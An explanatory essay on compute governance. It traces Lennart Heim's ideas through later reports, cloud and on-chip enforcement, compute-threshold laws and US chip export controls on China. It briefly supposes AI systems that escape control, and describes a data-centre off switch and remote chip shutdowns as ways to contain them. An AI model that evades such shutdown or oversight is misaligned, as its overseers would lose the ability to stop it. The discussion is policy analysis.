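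This explains well who will be ahead, but being ahead doesn't always protect anyone. Even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. The leaders' advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling, as in recognising handwritten digits, where accuracy passed 99% in the early 2000s. Some dangerous systems may never need much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons.

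They acknowledge all of these limits and claim only that overseeing large investors helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". They don't estimate how long that is.

The paper also changes the purpose of compute governance. In 2021, Heim wanted to keep compute from less cautious actors. By 2023, he and his co-authors wanted governments to watch the largest developers, however cautious, because new dangers would appear there first. This approach doesn't require judging anyone's caution, and suits a tool that measures only quantity. Pilz and colleagues expect capabilities to spread, so they mostly want governments to use the early warning to prepare. But where defence might fail, as with AI systems that nobody can control, they want governments to develop ways of restricting the spread in advance.

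In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Heim acknowledged limits to compute governance. If a new algorithm let everyone train GPT-4 on a smartphone, he said, he would struggle to govern such systems. Without such a breakthrough, controlling compute "buys us a couple of more years". After that, he and Wiblin saw little alternative to relying on the stronger AI systems of governments and large companies to defend against everyone else's. Wiblin and Harris describe that prospect as "more terrifying than reassuring", since people would be too slow to take part in the defence.

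### Who would enforce it?

In the same interview, Heim called it an "open question" whether anyone could stop people from gathering large amounts of compute. He was hopeful because regulators would have few actors to watch. Probably fewer than 30 in the world were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. Specialised AI chips also made up less than 1% of all chips, so regulators could leave phones and laptops alone. He suggested a register of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, perhaps voluntary at first, with cloud providers enforcing the rules later.

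Cloud providers, however, know little about what their customers do, and their business depends on that privacy. Netflix rents computers from Amazon, a direct competitor in video streaming, because it trusts that Amazon can't see its work. A provider can be sure only of how many chips a customer used and for how many hours. That is enough to calculate the largest training run the customer could have done, but not to tell whether the customer was training an AI model or simulating the weather.

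In the appendix to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim raises the possibility of enforcement through the chips themselves. He asks whether anyone could turn hardware off remotely, and whether attackers could use flaws in ordinary processors, such as Spectre and Meltdown, to take over or disable other people's compute. He offers no answers, and says his list of questions is "not a research agenda or anything close to it".

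In one later answer, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in every AI chip. Each block checks a digital signature to confirm that the chip has a genuine licence to run. It also generates a random number for each new licence, so that nobody can reuse an old one. The large number of blocks is meant to defeat an attacker who opens the chip and tampers with some of them. Petrie has not yet shown that the design survives a real attack.

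Heim had become wary of such ideas by 2023. Policymakers "just always love hardware", he said, but hardware isn't secure, and an owner with physical access to a chip can tamper with it. He preferred to keep chips in large data centres, where customers use them over the internet and the provider can cut off a customer's access at any time. He thought data centres might need "a big red off switch" in case an AI system got out of control. But some of the largest AI developers, such as Google, are cloud providers themselves, so someone other than the provider would have to be able to press it.

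## What did later research and law do with these ideas?

The best-documented legacy of *Transformative AI and Compute* is its training-compute data, which Heim had collected in a shared spreadsheet with Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and two others. His *Transformative AI and Compute Reading list*, a guide to the field that he updated until 2024, links to the same spreadsheet as the database behind the 2022 study of compute trends. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* lists Heim as one of the group's seven founding members.

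The text itself had less visible influence. Sevilla and colleagues cite it in a web summary of their 2022 study for the uncontroversial point that AI hardware has become more powerful and specialised. Heim's reading list reuses the sequence's title, but he directs newcomers to his later work first and lists the 2021 governance section much further down. He probably did more to advance the ideas through his own career. He became a researcher at GovAI, then led the compute team at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and now works independently in Washington.

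Tim Hwang wrote about computing power and the social impact of AI in 2018, three years before Heim's 2021 sequence. Heim's reading list calls this "early work", but the sequence doesn't cite it. The sequence does cite Saif Khan, whose earlier work at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mapped the chip supply chain and showed where the United States and its allies had the most leverage. Khan later worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and the Commerce Department, which gave him a much more direct route to influencing US export controls than Heim had through forum posts.

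### The 2024 framework

In February 2024, Heim and 18 co-authors expanded the 500-word sketch into a full report, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). They base their case on four properties of compute: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and a few companies dominate its supply chain. Heim had covered most of this in 2021, though he treated quantifiability mainly as useful for forecasting.

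The larger change is in how governments might use compute. Heim's governance section had one aim, to restrict less cautious actors, while Sastry and colleagues describe three uses and give four example policies for each.

| Use | Example policies |
|---|---|
| Visibility: knowing who is developing what | Estimate developers' capabilities from public information about their compute; require developers and cloud providers to report training compute; keep an international register of AI chips; monitor workloads in ways that protect privacy |
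| Allocation: influencing who builds which systems, and when | Favour beneficial projects; spread AI development within and across countries; change the overall pace of progress; pool resources in a joint megaproject |
| Enforcement: making sure developers follow the rules | Limit the networking between chips; control chips remotely; require several parties to approve risky training runs; enforce norms digitally |

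Some of these proposals develop ideas from the 2021 posts. For instance, developers would report their training compute to a regulator as well as in their papers. The networking limit uses the bottleneck Heim described in his first post. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a chip with a slow connection to its neighbours can still run a small model but isn't much use in a large cluster.

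The authors say they "vary significantly" in which of the listed policies, if any, they would want, and that some of the policies still need fundamental research. They also warn of dangers, whereas Heim's governance section in 2021 mentioned none. Monitoring could expose personal data and trade secrets, and whoever controls compute could gain too much power over AI. People might also smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain.

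To limit the harm, Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale and non-AI computing, regularly review the list of controlled technologies, and add legal and procedural safeguards. They would use compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs. This programme is narrower than the abstract's long list of possibilities suggests. It also partly addresses the worry about who decides which actors are cautious, because everyone above a certain size would face the same rules.

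GovAI's profile *Lennart Heim* includes two papers on cloud companies. In one from 2023, Heim and Janet Egan propose that the US government require these companies to verify their customers' identities, much as banks must. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), he and his co-authors give cloud companies four jobs: securing AI systems, keeping records for regulators, checking customers' activity, and acting against those who break the rules. Verifying what customers do is the hardest, since a provider usually can't see what they compute.

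Heim distrusts controls built into chips because an owner can tamper with them. Such controls also do nothing about chips already sold, but that problem may fade quickly. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, today's chips will make up only about a sixth of it in two years.

### Compute thresholds

Governments have put one of these ideas into law fairly directly. This is the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23 operations, still a thousand times what AlphaFold had needed.

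President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above the order's main threshold of 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, which came out a month later, so no publicly known model had crossed that threshold while the order was in force.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

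California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, brought back the threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. Developers must publish a report when they release a model above the threshold, and those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same threshold.

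A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 projection ranges from 61 models if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. These figures include only well-known models and treat all versions built on one training run as a single model, so a regulator who counted every version would find more. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

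Kaplan's statement that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations suggests the opposite problem. California counts the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, and Anthropic's figure apparently includes it too, so most of these models would fall below the state's line, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic may still have duties under the law, since a single model above the line makes a company a "frontier developer" and Kaplan said only "most". But it wouldn't have to publish the required report for models below the line. Europe's lower line would still cover any of them above 10^25.

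Critics had expected something like this. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. A good example came a few months later from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its V3 model has 37 billion parameters active for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

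That is a third of the EU's compute threshold. Yet R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

Heim and Leonie Koessler had replied to criticism of this kind in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defend it as a first filter, because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and a threshold spares the many developers who train only small models. They argue that models above the threshold should get closer scrutiny, such as tests of what they can do, and that the precautions should depend on the results.

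A regulator can test a harmless model that crosses a compute threshold and then leave it alone, which is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch such models. This doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody is obliged to examine them. The European Commission can partly remedy this by designating a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it, but someone has to notice the model first.

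Moving the threshold wouldn't solve the problem either, because people want it to serve incompatible purposes. To mark a fixed level of capability, it has to fall as algorithms improve. At Ho and colleagues' rate of 6-fold improvement a year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 after about 15 months. But the threshold will probably have to rise if it is meant to keep the number of covered models manageable, as Epoch AI said.

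Another approach, suggested by Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument for watching the biggest spenders, is to regulate companies by what they spend on AI. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a version of this in 2025. It suits Anthropic's case well, because the company spends heavily on research compute, whatever the size of its final training runs. But it would miss a small company that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model. It also gives up much of what made compute thresholds attractive, because measuring research spending is an accounting question that leaves more room for argument.

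### Export controls

US governments have mostly used their power over access to compute against China. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to sell China any chip that was both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, the speed of Nvidia's A100. Nvidia then made versions for China with slower connections. A year later, the bureau brought those versions under the licence rule by dropping the connection test and looking mainly at processing speed.

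In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips. The rule would also have controlled exports of the parameters of the most powerful unpublished models, those trained with 10^26 or more operations. Heim, then at RAND, published an explanation of the rule and why he thought it was needed. After industry and allies protested, the Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

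That left Chinese companies free to rent chips they couldn't buy. A company in Beijing could train a model over the internet on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence.

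The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. US companies operating there are exempt if suppliers report the shipments. Separate provisions make it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. The bureau formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule at the same time.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the limit for "significant" compute as 12 million units of total processing performance. One unit is a trillion operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. Running at a third of their peak speed, those chips would take nearly 13 years to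 carry out 10^26 operations.

The limit is therefore far below what a frontier training run needs. It applies to each data centre, or to a group of centres networked to work as one. A Chinese company could presumably still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites and use them to run trained models, though they would be poorly suited to training one large model.

Heim predicted in 2021 that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly and might class it as a weapon "within the next decades". The restrictions came within a year, but US law still treats the chips as goods with both civilian and military uses, not as weapons. The forecast was good, but that doesn't mean the sequence influenced the policy.

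The new rule also resembles Egan and Heim's proposal for cloud companies, because data centres must now find out who owns their customers. But Chinese laboratories need a licence and American ones don't, regardless of how careful they are.

The bureau cites national security, saying Chinese companies could use the compute for AI that helps with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, which it says don't pose the same threat. The controls target the chips that data centres use to train AI. As Heim pointed out to Wiblin and Harris, these chips aren't parts for weapons; tanks and rockets use much simpler ones.

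Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule on remote access the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The scandal partly concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying US compute to Chinese customers. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

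Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes an argument by Anthropic and others that the United States can slow its own AI development only if China slows down too. On that view, export controls make a safety policy possible at home. The threshold laws in Europe and California have a more direct aim, to make developers manage the risks of their own models.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

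The evidence on how well chip export controls work is mixed, partly because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Yet DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed with slower connections to comply with the 2022 rule. V3 is good evidence that a company can do a lot with limited compute, but weaker evidence about the current controls, which ban the H800.

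Enforcement has also had gaps. Megaspeed made deals for a reported $12 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The US government has at times loosened the controls too, and has licensed exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. So China's progress since 2022 doesn't show what well-enforced controls would do.

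Others argue that the controls have backfired by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy from one another. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, describes a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. Khalid (2026), in *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, points to China's maturing chip-equipment makers and to Huawei's plans for commercial-scale production at 7 nanometres. That is real progress towards self-sufficiency, though TSMC used 7-nanometre manufacturing for the A100 in 2020. China was trying to build its own chip industry well before 2022, so the controls can't be the only cause of this progress.

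Rhodium Group modelled how far US computing capacity might exceed the compute available to Chinese companies in 2030. The result depends on US policy and on how fast China expands its own chip production.

| US policy | Slow Chinese expansion | Fast Chinese expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent compute from US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

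These are scenarios, not measured effects, and a lead in compute isn't the same as a lead in capabilities. They do show that the two sides disagree about how strict controls would affect Chinese chip production. If production would grow at the same speed under either policy, strict controls widen the American lead considerably. But Huang and others argue that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips. If strict controls turned a slow expansion into a fast one, the United States would have five times China's compute in 2030 under either policy. Strict controls would then widen the lead only temporarily. Rhodium Group puts American compute in 2027 at 12 times China's with strict controls and 6 times without them.
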